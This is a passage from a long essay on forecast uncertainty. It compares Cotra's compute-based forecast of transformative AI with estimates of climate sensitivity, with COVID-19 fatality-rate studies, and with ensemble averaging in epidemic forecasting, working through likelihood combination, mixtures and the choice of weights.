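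Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to adjust her forecast. He said that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed, that the other inputs were roughly right, and that rounding the study's figure up would still have given a date that was far too late. The commenter answered that there had been plenty of room, because the 2022 revision listed about five changes that shortened the forecast, and none was a simple increase in the algorithmic rate. The commenter is right that Cotra could have steered the result, but that doesn't show that she did, and the commenter conceded that the theory is very hard to falsify.

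The tournament does show how much a person's overall answer can differ from the one their own inputs imply. With the superforecasters' figures, Cotra's model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75%.

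## Narrowing the quantity with several lines of evidence

Cotra had one suitable study of algorithmic progress and no direct measurement of the compute requirement. Climate scientists have a similar anchor quantity in equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, but they have many more kinds of evidence about it. For four decades, the extra evidence hardly changed the estimated range. Then *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) combined three kinds of evidence in one calculation and cut the width of the range by more than half.

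### Four decades at 1.5 to 4.5 °C

The range goes back to a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney. Its report, the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), put the warming "near 3°C with a probable error of ± 1.5°C", based mainly on a few computer simulations. The panel did not estimate the chance that the true value lay outside the range. The IPCC's 2013 report repeated the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C and gave it a probability of at least 66%.

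Roe and Baker offered an explanation in 2007. By itself, a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 1.2 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. If each degree of warming causes a further f degrees, the first 1.2 °C leads to another 1.2 × f, which leads to another 1.2 × f², and so on. The total is

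warming = 1.2 / (1 − f)

In *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007), the feedback factor f averages 0.65 across a typical set of climate models, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

| Feedback f | 1 − f | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 (one standard deviation below) | 0.48 | 2.5 °C |
| 0.65 (average) | 0.35 | 3.4 °C |
| 0.78 (one standard deviation above) | 0.22 | 5.5 °C |

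Lowering f by 0.13 reduces the warming by 0.9 °C, but raising it by 0.13 adds 2 °C. When f is two standard deviations above its average, the warming is 13 °C. The effect is lopsided because the calculation divides by an uncertain number, as it does when a forecaster divides by an uncertain growth rate.

Clouds cause most of the uncertainty in f. Water vapour has a stronger feedback, but models agree on it more closely. Squaring the standard deviations that Roe and Baker list for two sets of models shows that clouds account for 63% of the variance in one set and 88% in the other.

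Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of the feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of climate sensitivity. They correctly predicted that the next IPCC report, published in 2013, would not change it much. But Hannart (2009) replied that, on their own assumptions, reducing the uncertainty in the feedbacks reduces the uncertainty in the sensitivity almost in proportion. The formula supports Hannart. If the standard deviation of f falls from 0.13 to 0.065, the middle 66% of the distribution shrinks from 2.5–5.3 °C to 2.9–4.2 °C. Roe and Baker had looked mainly at the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8 °C, which is about 18% whether the standard deviation is 0.10 or 0.20 but falls to 10% at 0.065. So uncertainty in the feedbacks has to fall a lot to shrink the upper tail much.

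### Multiplying likelihoods

Sherwood's team of 25 scientists used understanding of the physical processes, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. (They estimated a close relative of equilibrium sensitivity, based on the first 150 years after a sudden rise in carbon dioxide. In models the two differ by about 6% on average.)

For the physical processes, the team estimated six feedbacks separately and added them up. They estimated that, in total, each degree of warming makes the Earth lose an extra 1.3 watts of heat per square metre, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4 watts per square metre, so the Earth has to warm by 4/1.3, or about 3.1 °C, to get back into balance.

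The Earth has warmed by about 1 °C since the nineteenth century, but nobody knows exactly how much heating caused it, because air pollution particles have reflected some sunlight away. Evidence also suggests that the oceans have so far warmed in an unusual pattern that is temporarily limiting warming. In *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (2025), Marvel and Webb, who both worked on the 2020 assessment, give most likely values for the heat loss per degree that correspond to a sensitivity of 2.6 °C if the pattern is ignored and 4 °C if it is corrected for. They add that the correction may be too large.

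The most useful past climate was the coldest part of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago. The team estimated that the Earth was 5 °C colder then, and that large ice sheets, lower greenhouse gas levels and other changes had caused an energy deficit of 8.4 watts per square metre. This gives 0.6 °C per watt per square metre, or about 2.4 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Evidence from a warm period about three million years ago suggested 3.2 °C for a doubling.

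To combine these, the team calculated the likelihood of every possible sensitivity, which is how probable the evidence would be if that value were the true one. A sensitivity of 6 °C, for example, has a likelihood of about 0.35 for the cold periods and 0.4 for the warm one, on a scale where the best-fitting value scores 1. Multiplying them gives 0.14, so 6 °C fits the two together much worse than it fits either alone. The team multiplied the likelihoods from all the evidence by a prior (the probability they gave each value before looking at the evidence) and rescaled the result to total 100%. They did this with a Monte Carlo simulation, weighting each of hundreds of millions of draws by how well it fitted the evidence.

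They estimated a median of 3.1 °C, with a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. The 66% range is 1.3 °C wide, compared with 3 °C in 2013. Most of the narrowing came from raising the lower end. The historical record was the strongest evidence against low values, and evidence from the ice age was the strongest against high ones.

Sherwood and colleagues also asked what would have to be true for an extreme value to be right. A sensitivity of 1 °C would fit the ice age only if the cooling was just 3 °C, the smallest published estimate, and the ice sheets had two to four times their usual estimated effect. Readers who distrust the statistics can judge for themselves whether those conditions are plausible.

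### How much narrowing to expect

Suppose three independent estimates of a quantity each have a standard deviation of 1.5. The information in an estimate is measured by its precision, which is one divided by its variance, and precisions add when likelihoods are multiplied. Each estimate has a precision of 1/1.5², or 0.444, so their combined precision is 1.333. The combined variance is 0.75, and the combined standard deviation is about 0.87.

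This works only if the errors are independent. If each pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their average is 1.22. Each further estimate of the same kind helps less, and even a hundred would only bring it down to 1.07. Sherwood and colleagues compare this to using thermometers. Reading the same thermometer twice adds no information, a thermometer that uses a different technology gives an independent reading, and a second one from the same manufacturer is somewhere in between.

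The combined standard deviation also doesn't depend on whether the estimates agree. It is 0.87 for estimates of 3, 3 and 3, and also for estimates of 0, 3 and 6, although the second set should make anyone suspect that something is wrong. Marvel and Webb call this the "Twin Peaks" problem. Combining two estimates that hardly overlap can give a very confident answer in the small region between them, even though the likelier explanation may be that they measure different things.

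For example, combining published estimates of the ice-age cooling gives a 90% range of 4.5 to 4.8 °C if the studies differ only by their stated errors. If they may also differ because of their methods, the range is 4.8 to 5.9 °C. One well-known reconstruction from 2020 gives 6.1 °C, so the first range is almost certainly too narrow.

### Testing independence and the prior

The three kinds of evidence in Sherwood's assessment may share errors, because climate models helped to interpret all of them. Modellers also know how much the Earth has warmed and may have discarded models that disagreed with the record. The team mostly used different parts of the models for each line of evidence, and checked the feedbacks against observations unrelated to historical warming. They also looked for errors that would bias two lines of evidence in the same direction. The most serious concerned the pattern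 of ocean warming. Allowing for it widened the 90% range based on the process and historical evidence from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C.

That tests for one suspected error. Leaving out a whole line of evidence is a cruder test, but it also covers errors nobody has thought of.

| Calculation | 66% range (°C) | 5% chance of exceeding (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence | 2.6–3.9 | 4.7 |
| Without physical processes | 2.4–4.1 | 5.2 |
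| Without historical warming | 2.3–3.7 | 4.6 |
| Without cold past climates | 2.6–4.1 | 5.1 |
| Without any past climates | 2.6–4.6 | 6.4 |
| All the evidence, different prior | 2.8–4.5 | 5.7 |
| Without physical processes, different prior | 2.8–5.2 | 6.9 |

The bottom of the 66% range never moves by more than 0.3 °C, but leaving out all the evidence from past climates raises the top a good deal, and so does changing the prior. The team's main prior treated all values of each feedback as equally probable, which makes very high sensitivities improbable from the start. The alternative treated every sensitivity up to 20 °C as equally probable, so a sensitivity between 10 and 20 °C started out as probable as one below 10 °C. It also requires the feedbacks to offset one another, and the team knew of no physical reason to assume that in advance.

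The IPCC's 2021 report gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4.0 °C, close to the 2020 result. It used the same broad kinds of evidence but did not multiply likelihoods. Marvel and Webb explain that the IPCC based its confidence on how well each line of evidence supported the range, and had only medium confidence in the upper end because the lines did not all support the same limit. This method guards against hidden dependence between the lines, but it loses information. If one line shows that the value is above 3 and another that it is between 0 and 4, together they put it between 3 and 4, a range that neither line supports alone.

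### The dispute since 2020

Both assessments relied heavily on past climates to exclude high values, but feedbacks may have been different in those climates, as *The radiative feedback continuum from Snowball Earth to an ice-free hothouse* points out. Much of the recent argument is therefore about the ice age.

James Hansen and colleagues put the sensitivity at 4.8 ± 1.2 °C in 2023, according to the newsletter article *Climate Sensitivity*. They think the ice age was about 7 °C colder. With Sherwood's deficit of 8.4 watts per square metre, that gives only 3.3 °C for a doubling, so a sensitivity of 4.8 °C also requires a smaller deficit, around 6 watts. Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, used Sherwood's method and code but corrected for where on the globe the cooling happened. The newsletter gives their range as 2.1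 to 4.1 °C. Hansen and Cooper use evidence from the same period and differ mostly over how to interpret it, so better temperature estimates alone will not close the gap.

Sherwood's estimate has also been challenged as too high. Nic Lewis, an independent researcher, reran the calculation with the same equations but a different kind of prior and revised inputs, and got a median of about 2.2 °C. *Addressing misconceptions about Climate Sensitivity research* (Lewis, 2025) defends his work against its critics.

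The newest evidence comes from satellites, which measure the difference between the energy reaching the Earth from the Sun and the energy leaving it. This imbalance is now the largest ever measured, over twice its level in the last decades of the twentieth century, according to Imperial College London's *Earth's climate continues to warm as heat accumulation reaches record levels* (2026). If the sensitivity were low, the Earth would shed extra heat quickly as it warmed, which would hold the imbalance down. The same newsletter reports a 2025 study by Myhre and colleagues in which models with low sensitivity failed to reproduce the trend from 2001 to 2023. *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude of Earth's energy imbalance* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026) compares 30 models with satellite data up to 2025. A model's imbalance was closely related to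 its sensitivity, and models with sensitivities between 3 and 5 °C matched the observations best.

The satellite result makes climate sensitivity values near 2 °C harder to defend, but it is weak evidence for values near 5 °C. Most of the 30 models underestimated the upward trend in the energy imbalance, and Carbon Brief's *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming* points out that cleaner air also raises the imbalance, because it has fewer particles to reflect sunlight. The satellite result also can't simply be multiplied into the 2020 calculation, because the historical evidence in that calculation already included an estimate of the imbalance and was uncertain largely because of the same particles.

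### Why the COVID-19 fatality rate was easier

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the infection fatality rate seemed about as hard to estimate as climate sensitivity. In early March 2020, the World Health Organization said that about 3.4% of reported cases had died. *Assessing the age specificity of infection fatality rates for COVID-19* explains that official counts missed most mild infections and that access to tests varied from place to place. Later that month, the Imperial College team behind CovidSim assumed that 0.9% of all infections in Britain would be fatal.

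Researchers could fix the problem by testing samples of the population for antibodies, which show who has been infected. In New York City, a survey in late April implied about 1.5 million infections. Almost 16,000 people had died by mid-May, or about 1.1% of those infected. Including 4,500 probable deaths raises this to 1.4%. In Ireland, a survey that summer found three times as many infections as confirmed cases among people aged 12 to 69. According to *The Study to Investigate COVID-19 Infection in People Living in Ireland (SCOPI)*, the death rate for that group was 0.32% of infections (95% interval 0.22 to 0.48%), compared with 0.97% of confirmed cases.

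By October, Ioannidis (2020), in *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data*, had collected 61 studies and eight preliminary national estimates. The median rate across 51 locations was 0.27%, but estimates ran from zero to 1.63%. The surveys had not converged on one number, partly because there isn't one. *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates derived from serological data vary with income* breaks the New York figures down by age:

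| Age | Deaths per 100,000 infections |
|---|---|
| 0–17 | 1.5 |
| 18–44 | 63 |
| 45–64 | 520 |
| 65–74 | 1,900 |

The rate for the oldest group shown is more than a thousand times the rate for children. Some of the apparent uncertainty about a single rate was therefore variation between people, which a forecaster could handle by using a separate rate for each age group. Researchers soon had the data to estimate these rates. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* draws on 718 surveys in 36 countries.

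The fatality rate is deaths divided by infections. People can count both, and only the number of infections was missing. An antibody survey measures that number almost directly and takes weeks, and teams using different tests in different countries make largely separate mistakes. The errors were still significant, especially where few people had been infected. Where 1.7% of people have had the virus, a test that wrongly finds antibodies in 1% of the others inflates the count by more than half. But researchers can check a test against blood samples taken before the pandemic. Climate scientists have only one Earth, which has not yet reached equilibrium with doubled carbon dioxide, so every estimate of climate sensitivity depends on a model.

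Even so, the surveys came too late for the first decisions. Britain changed its policy in March 2020, a month before New York's survey.

### Applying the test to brain compute

Large training runs can rule out the low end of the range for the compute requirement. Cotra excluded requirements below AlphaStar's compute, and later runs have used far more compute. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year for five years, the Grok 4 run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. It did not produce a transformative AI, which counts against most of the lifetime hypothesis, whose median is 10²⁸ FLOP. But that hypothesis had only 5% of the weight. A failed run is also weak evidence, because the developers may have had enough compute but the wrong data or training method.

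No comparable evidence rules out the top of the range. The only way to show that 10³⁸ FLOP is more than enough is to succeed with less, and by then nobody needs the forecast. By contrast, ice-age evidence can count against a climate sensitivity of 6 °C before the planet has warmed that much.

The estimates of the brain's speed come from fairly different methods. Carlsmith got 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by counting signals, and scaling up from the retina gives 10¹² to 10²⁰. If the errors are independent and each range covers two standard deviations either side of its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, multiplying the likelihoods gives about 10¹³·⁴ to 10¹⁷. This range spans 3.6 orders of magnitude, compared with 4 from counting signals alone, because the retina estimate is too wide to add much. In Cotra's formula, that narrows the spread in the compute requirement by about 0.7 orders of magnitude. The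 effective horizon length, which accounts for up to nine orders of magnitude, has no independent measurements to combine.

The prior would also matter far more than it does for the climate. Suppose someone knows only that the requirement lies between 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. The chance that it is above 10⁴⁰ is 90% if every number of FLOP in that range is equally probable, but 8% if every order of magnitude is equally probable. In the climate case, changing the prior moved the median by 0.4 °C, because there was enough evidence to limit its effect.

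Cotra's six hypotheses are rival accounts of what training requires, not independent measurements of one quantity, and at most one of them needs to be roughly right. The lifetime hypothesis centers on 10²⁸ FLOP and the evolution hypothesis on 10⁴¹. If each had a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, multiplying their distributions would give a confident estimate of 10³⁴·⁵, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 orders of magnitude, in a region that both hypotheses make very unlikely. Cotra instead took a weighted average of the distributions, which leaves the range wide and makes the answer depend on the weights.

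## Averaging over models and anchors

Cotra's weighted average keeps the disagreement between rival hypotheses. Multiplying their probability distributions would remove it, and some other common ways of averaging forecasts remove most of it.

### Three ways to average

A mixture, or linear pool, is a weighted sum of probability distributions. For any value x, let F₁(x) be the probability, according to hypothesis 1, that the true value is x or less, and let w₁ be the weight on that hypothesis. The mixture is

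F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + …

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to the lifetime hypothesis, centred on 10²⁸ FLOP, and the evolution hypothesis, centred on 10⁴¹, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The chance that 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough is 84% under the lifetime hypothesis and practically zero under the evolution hypothesis, so the averaged forecast is 42%.

Quantile averaging fixes the probability and averages the values. If Q₁(p) is the value with a fraction p of hypothesis 1's probability below it, the average is

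Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p) + …

The 10th percentiles of the two distributions are 10²⁵·⁴ and 10³⁸·⁴ FLOP, so their average on a logarithmic scale is 10³¹·⁹ FLOP. Averaging every percentile this way gives a single bell curve halfway between the two hypotheses.

| Method | Centre (FLOP) | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Chance of a requirement between 10³³ and 10³⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 10³⁴·⁵ | 6.8 | 0.6% |
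| Quantile average | 10³⁴·⁵ | 2.0 | 55% |
| Multiplying the distributions | 10³⁴·⁵ | 1.4 | 71% |

All three methods have the same centre, but only the mixture reflects the fact that both hypotheses make that region very unlikely.

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) argues that the right way to combine forecasts depends on why they differ. A mixture suits forecasts that describe different possible worlds, while quantile averaging suits noisy versions of one distribution, because their differences are like sampling error and should cancel.

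They tested this on a simulated year-long outbreak among 1,000 people. Two of four models assumed that immunity wears off, and two assumed that it lasts, so the total number of cases could be between 500 and 1,000 if the disease died out after one wave, or between 1,500 and 2,000 if it kept circulating. The mixture kept both ranges, while quantile averaging moved the higher one to between 1,000 and 1,500. The mixture scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes. For the peak week, which comes before immunity has time to fade, the models differed mainly in how fast they assumed the disease spreads. Quantile averaging then did slightly better overall, and scored better 71% of the time when the true speed was the average of the models' speeds. The simulated outcomes came from the same family of models as the forecasts, so the true explanation was always among those considered, which is not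 guaranteed in real forecasting.

Bayesian model averaging is a mixture whose weights come from data:

P(x | data) = P(M₁ | data) × P(x | M₁, data) + P(M₂ | data) × P(x | M₂, data) + …

After new data, the weight on model M₁ is proportional to its earlier weight times the probability of the data if M₁ is true. Suppose the Grok 4 run, equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, had shown that the requirement is at least that high. If each of Cotra's hypotheses has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the probability of this result was 31% under the lifetime hypothesis, 84% under the short-horizon hypothesis, and almost 100% under the others. The weight on the lifetime hypothesis falls from 5% to under 2%, the short-horizon weight falls from 20% to 18%, and no other weight changes by more than about two percentage points. Cotra did something similar by hand in 2020, choosing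 the weights after she considered how much of each distribution she had cut off.

With a lot of data, Bayesian model averaging usually puts nearly all the weight on whichever model fits best, even if every model on the list is wrong. Cotra has the opposite problem. The data hardly distinguish between most of her hypotheses, so the weights stay close to where she set them.

### Where the spread in Cotra's forecast comes from

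The variance of a mixture has two parts. With μ as the overall mean, and μ₁ and σ₁ as the mean and standard deviation of hypothesis 1, the law of total variance gives

σ² = (w₁σ₁² + w₂σ₂² + …) + (w₁(μ₁ − μ)² + w₂(μ₂ − μ)² + …)

The first bracket is the average uncertainty within the hypotheses, and the second is the disagreement between them. Applying this to Cotra's forecast requires setting aside the 10% she gave to "none of these", rescaling the other weights to sum to 100%, and treating the medians as means.

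| Hypothesis | Median (FLOP) | Rescaled weight | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 6% | 20% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 22% | 23% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 11% | 1% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 33% | 0% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 17% | 17% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 11% | 39% |

The mean is 10³⁴·⁵ FLOP, and the disagreement has a standard deviation of about 3.5 orders of magnitude. (It is 3.6 with Cotra's lifetime median of 10²⁷ from before she cut off the low end.) The lifetime and evolution hypotheses together have a sixth of the weight but cause 59% of the disagreement, because they are so far from the mean. Cotra spent much less time on them than on the three horizon hypotheses, and wrote that she had thought least about the evolution hypothesis.

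Cotra did not state the spread within most of the hypotheses, but her inputs allow a rough estimate. Each horizon hypothesis covers three orders of magnitude of effective horizon length, with every order equally likely, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.9 orders of magnitude. If Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed covers two standard deviations either side of its centre, it adds a standard deviation of about 1.8 under Cotra's formula. The combined standard deviation is about 2.0. If all six hypotheses have that spread, the variance is 4 within hypotheses and 11.9 between them, so disagreement between hypotheses accounts for 75% of the total.

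That share is probably too high, because Cotra gave the lifetime and evolution hypotheses much wider distributions, built with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. Using 5 for those two raises the variance within hypotheses to 7.5 and lowers the share due to disagreement between hypotheses to 61%. The overall standard deviation is then 4.4 orders of magnitude, one fifth of the 22 orders that Cotra gave as the span of the whole distribution.

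On these figures, learning the brain's speed exactly would remove only about a tenth of the variance, although Carlsmith's report was devoted to that question. Finding out which hypothesis is right would remove well over half.

In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, several teams forecast the effects of reopening a county during the COVID-19 pandemic. The differences between models were at least as large as the uncertainty within any one of them. A single model tended to capture less than half of the combined uncertainty, so a county that relied on any one team would have been too confident.

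Quantile averaging would have hidden most of the disagreement in Cotra's case too. If each hypothesis has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the mixture gives a 19% chance that 10³¹ FLOP would be enough, while a quantile average gives 4%.

### What changing the weights does

Cotra thought a 25% weight on "none of these" could also be defensible. The last row of the table combines that weight with a one-third chance that the long-horizon compute or less is enough, which is the lowest figure she could see someone choosing. Her own figure was 80%. The table uses the simple version with a standard deviation of 2 throughout, puts back the weight on "none of these", and treats that outcome as a requirement above all the others.

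| Weights in % (lifetime, short, genome, medium, long, evolution, none) | Median requirement (FLOP) | Chance that 10³¹ is enough | Chance that 10⁴⁰ is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's: 5, 20, 10, 30, 15, 10, 10 | 10³⁴·⁹ | 17% | 19% |
| Equal: 15 for each hypothesis, 10 for none | 10³⁴·⁸ | 24% | 23% |
| Double for the two cheapest: 10, 40, 10, 20, 5, 5, 10 | 10³²·⁸ | 31% | 14% |
| Cotra's pessimistic limits: 2, 8, 4, 13, 6, 42, 25 | 10⁴⁰·⁶ | 7% | 55% |

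Equal weights hardly change the median, because Cotra's list is roughly symmetrical around the medium-horizon hypothesis. Doubling the weight on the two hypotheses that require the least compute lowers the median by 2.1 orders of magnitude, which brings the date forward by a little under four years at 3.6-fold annual growth. The pessimistic weights delay the date by about ten years.

The low end of the distribution is more sensitive to the weights. The chance that 10³¹ FLOP is enough ranges from 7% to 31%, so two people who accept all six medians can still differ more than fourfold on a question about the next few years. For that question, the weights on the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses matter more than anything else in the mixture.

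Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because they depend on how the hypotheses are divided up. Cotra split the horizon lengths into three groups "somewhat arbitrarily". With equal weights, those three horizon hypotheses get half of the weight. Merging them into one would cut their share to a quarter without any change in the evidence.

### Why an average often beats its members

For estimates of a single number, averaging comes with a guarantee:

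(average estimate − truth)² = average of (each estimate − truth)² − variance of the estimates

The squared error of an average forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, and the difference equals their variance. Suppose the true compute requirement is about 2 × 10³³ FLOP, or 10³³·³, the figure that Crox's revision of Davidson's model implies for 2020 methods. The lifetime median is then 5.3 orders of magnitude too low and the evolution median 7.7 too high, so their average squared error is 43.7. Their midpoint on a log scale, 10³⁴·⁵, is 1.2 orders of magnitude too high, a squared error of 1.4. The difference of 42.3 is the variance of the two medians.

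This is why the errors in Cotra's highest and lowest hypotheses could cancel out. But the average is more accurate than each of its members only if they err in different directions. If the true requirement were 10²⁷ FLOP, the midpoint would be 7.5 orders of magnitude too high, while the lifetime median would be off by only one.

### The epidemic forecasting hubs

Epidemiologists have tested averaging far more often than AI forecasters have, because they can compare last month's forecasts with what happened. In April 2020 a group at the University of Massachusetts and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. It had collected forecasts from 110 models by May 2022, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Each week the hub combined the latest forecasts into one, known as an ensemble.

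Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models, including the ensemble, on their forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks. Their score penalises intervals for being wide and for missing the outcome. The ensemble's error was 39% lower than that of a baseline model that predicted deaths would stay at the latest week's level. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time. For most individual models the figure was below 85%, and for one it was only 31%.

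The best individual model did nearly as well as the ensemble, with an error 37% below the baseline's, but averaging didn't require anyone to know in April 2020 which model that would be. The ensemble ranked in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts, although it produced the best forecast less often than any other model.

The ensemble did worst when accuracy mattered most. The models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling, and averaging does not cancel errors in the same direction. In some waves, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes.

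The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub projected further ahead, from three months to a year. In each round, its organisers specified four scenarios, for example high or low vaccine uptake combined with a more or less transmissible variant, and four to nine teams projected cases, hospitalisations and deaths under each. After the first few rounds, the hub combined the teams' projections as a trimmed mixture, which drops the highest and lowest probabilities at each value and averages the rest. According to *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, the ensemble's 95% intervals for cases contained the outcome 79% of the time, compared with 40% for the median individual model.

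Even this figure makes the method look better than it is, because it covers only the scenarios and weeks that came closest to reality. New variants that the scenarios had not anticipated made 7 of the 14 published rounds obsolete, on average 22 weeks after the projections began, and the evaluators excluded the weeks after that.

Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, conclude that no single way of combining forecasts works best everywhere. A plain mixture of short-term forecasts tends to be too wide. For its main COVID-19 forecasts, the Forecast Hub used the median of the models' quantiles, which did about as well as a weighted mean and held up better when the accuracy of individual models changed. For longer COVID-19 projections, individual models were more overconfident and the trimmed mixture did best. The theoretical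 reason is that a mixture of different forecasts is always too wide if each forecast is well calibrated, meaning that its 95% intervals contain the outcome 95% of the time, and likewise for other intervals. The extra width helps only if the individual forecasts are too narrow. Forecasts of transformative AI look much more like the longer COVID-19 projections.

In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) used later influenza seasons to test whether weights based on recent accuracy do better than a plain average. They compared several weighting schemes with the unweighted median that the US government uses. The table gives the error of two of these schemes for national hospital admissions, divided by the error of the unweighted median, so values below 1 mean a scheme did better than the median.

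| Scheme | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weighted by the last two weeks' accuracy | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Median weighted by the last six weeks' accuracy | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |

A different weighted scheme beat the plain median each season, and the one that won in 2024–25 had been more than twice as bad two years earlier. Frutos and colleagues suggest keeping the plain median for now.

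*Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* reports that averaging models cut the error for influenza to less than half that of the typical individual model, but made forecasts for COVID-19 slightly worse than the typical model's. COVID-19 admissions changed slowly that season and were easy to forecast, so averaging could improve little on the individual models.

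### Climate models and unequal votes

Climate research centres run the same experiments on their own models, and for years the standard summary was an average that weighted every model equally. But the centres share code, so this average counts a widely used component many times. It also gives a model that reproduces the past badly as much weight as one that reproduces it well.

Knutti and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, proposed to correct both faults. The weight on model i is proportional to

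exp(−Dᵢ² / σ_D²) / (1 + sum over every other model j of exp(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²))

Dᵢ is the distance between model i and observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. If three models are identical, each copy adds 1 to the denominator, so each model's weight is divided by three. A model whose distance from observations equals σ_D gets 37% of the weight it would have at zero distance, and at twice that distance it gets 2%. For Arctic sea ice, the weighted projections had a narrower range and showed a faster decline than the plain average.

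The researcher still has to choose σ_D and σ_S. A small σ_D puts nearly all the weight on one or two models, and a large one gives the plain average. Knutti and colleagues checked their choice by treating one model's output as the truth and testing whether the weighted average of the others predicted it.

The plain average caused more trouble in the next generation of models, some of which had a climate sensitivity above 5 °C, the top of the IPCC's "very likely" range. Hausfather and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations: recognize the 'hot model' problem*, warned that researchers who averaged all the models would overstate future warming. They suggested leaving out models whose response to carbon dioxide was outside the assessed range, or studying the effects of a given amount of warming whenever it arrives. Researchers could tell which models were too hot only because evidence from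 historical warming and past climates had already limited the sensitivity. Without that evidence, an average would have been the obvious choice.

### Where averaging fails

Averaging cannot correct an assumption that all the averaged estimates share. The largest error in Cotra's forecast was in algorithmic progress, which she expected to be slow under every hypothesis, so spreading the weight over six estimates of the requirement did not correct it. Epidemic ensembles have the same weakness, because their models often use the same surveillance data.

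One remedy is to add a source that is likely to make different mistakes, but the source also has to contain information the others lack. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, tried this with Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. For 16 weekly markets on US influenza hospitalisations between January and May 2026, they looked for the best way to combine the market forecasts with the government's ensemble. The best weight on the markets was zero under two of three scoring rules and 18% under the third, where the gain was negligible. Trading volumes were small, and some bets were on totals lower than the number already counted. A larger and better-informed market might have improved the forecasts more.

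Someone also has to estimate the weights, and for compute requirements, uncertainty about the weights largely replaces the original uncertainty about the anchor quantity. The influenza results support the usual defence of equal weights, which is that they are hard to beat. But those results come from models that forecast the same thing every week, so someone notices a bad model before it does much harm. Nobody can score the lifetime and evolution hypotheses this way, because there are no past transformative AIs. For such hypotheses it is more honest to publish the forecast under several sets of weights than to defend one set, since readers can then see that the median stays about the same under some changes to the weights, while the near-term probability does so under few.

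The hardest case is a possibility that nobody included. Unforeseen variants invalidated half of the Scenario Modeling Hub's published rounds, and averaging the models could not prevent this. From 2022, its organisers devoted part of each set of scenarios to a hypothetical, unspecified variant that could evade immunity, and the evaluators judged that those later rounds stayed valid throughout.

Cotra's 10% for "none of these" is the same kind of precaution. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case, so her forecast could not exceed 90% by 2100. But the 10% covers only requirements above the evolution hypothesis. If researchers find a method that needs less computation and that none of the six hypotheses describes, the forecast allows for it only through the lower tails of the hypotheses' distributions, and Cotra also set the width of those tails by judgement.

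## Asking experts for the uncertain quantity

Cotra used her own judgement to choose the weights on her hypotheses and the width of their tails. In structured expert judgement, organisers put such questions to a panel of specialists, following a protocol fixed in advance, and turn the answers into a probability distribution. Analysts have used it for volcanic eruptions, nuclear waste and the spread of disease, where decisions can't wait for better data.

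### How an elicitation runs

The organisers first choose a quantity that someone could in principle observe. In *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, experts estimated the chance that a named health zone would report more than 2, 6 or 20 cases in the coming month. Anyone could look up the count a month later. Cotra's effective horizon length would be a poor choice, because nobody could observe it in a finished training run and two experts might mean different things by the same number. The wording should also match how experts normally think about the quantity. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn that asking for the inverse of a familiar ratio makes the task much harder.

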